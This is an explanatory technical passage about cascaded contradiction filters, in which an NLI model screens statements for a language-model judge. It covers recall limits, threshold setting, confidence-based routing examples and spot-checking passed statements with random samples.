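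When an NLI model selects the statements that a language-model judge checks, the judge can't recover a contradiction that the NLI model scores too low, because it never receives the statement. Recall for the whole filter is the NLI model's recall multiplied by the judge's recall on the statements it receives. If the NLI model finds 80% of the contradictions, the filter's recall can't exceed 80%, even with a perfect judge. The contradictions the NLI model misses are also the ones where a judge would help most, such as a swapped role, an ignored "not" or a conflict that depends on two sentences.

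The threshold for the NLI screen should therefore be lower than for an NLI model used alone, because a false alarm adds only one judge call, while a missed contradiction reaches the reader. A developer can lower the threshold until the screen flags, say, 98% of the contradictions in a labelled sample, rather than fixing it at 0.7, and then check whether the screen still saves enough judge calls to be worthwhile.

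Some systems send uncertain claims, rather than suspicious ones, to another model for checking. GauntletScore skips its slowest model only when two faster models both classify a claim as supported with high confidence. This settled 20% of the test claims, and 98.7% of those verdicts were right, but the slow model still had to process the other 80%. Hobbs and Hinson also describe an experiment by Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in which a decision model sent claims to a frontier model when its confidence was low. The savings depended on how many claims it sent, and the confidence signal contributed little. *HalluScan* estimates that choosing a method by predicted risk would cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with an AUROC of 0.634. But that AUROC is a weighted average of the separate methods' scores, not a measurement of the combined system.

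Whichever rule selects statements for the judge, a developer can find out which contradictions the filter misses by also sending the judge a small random sample of the statements that passed. If the judge flags 1% of the sample as contradictions and a person confirms them, the filter is letting through about ten contradictions in every 1,000 passed statements.
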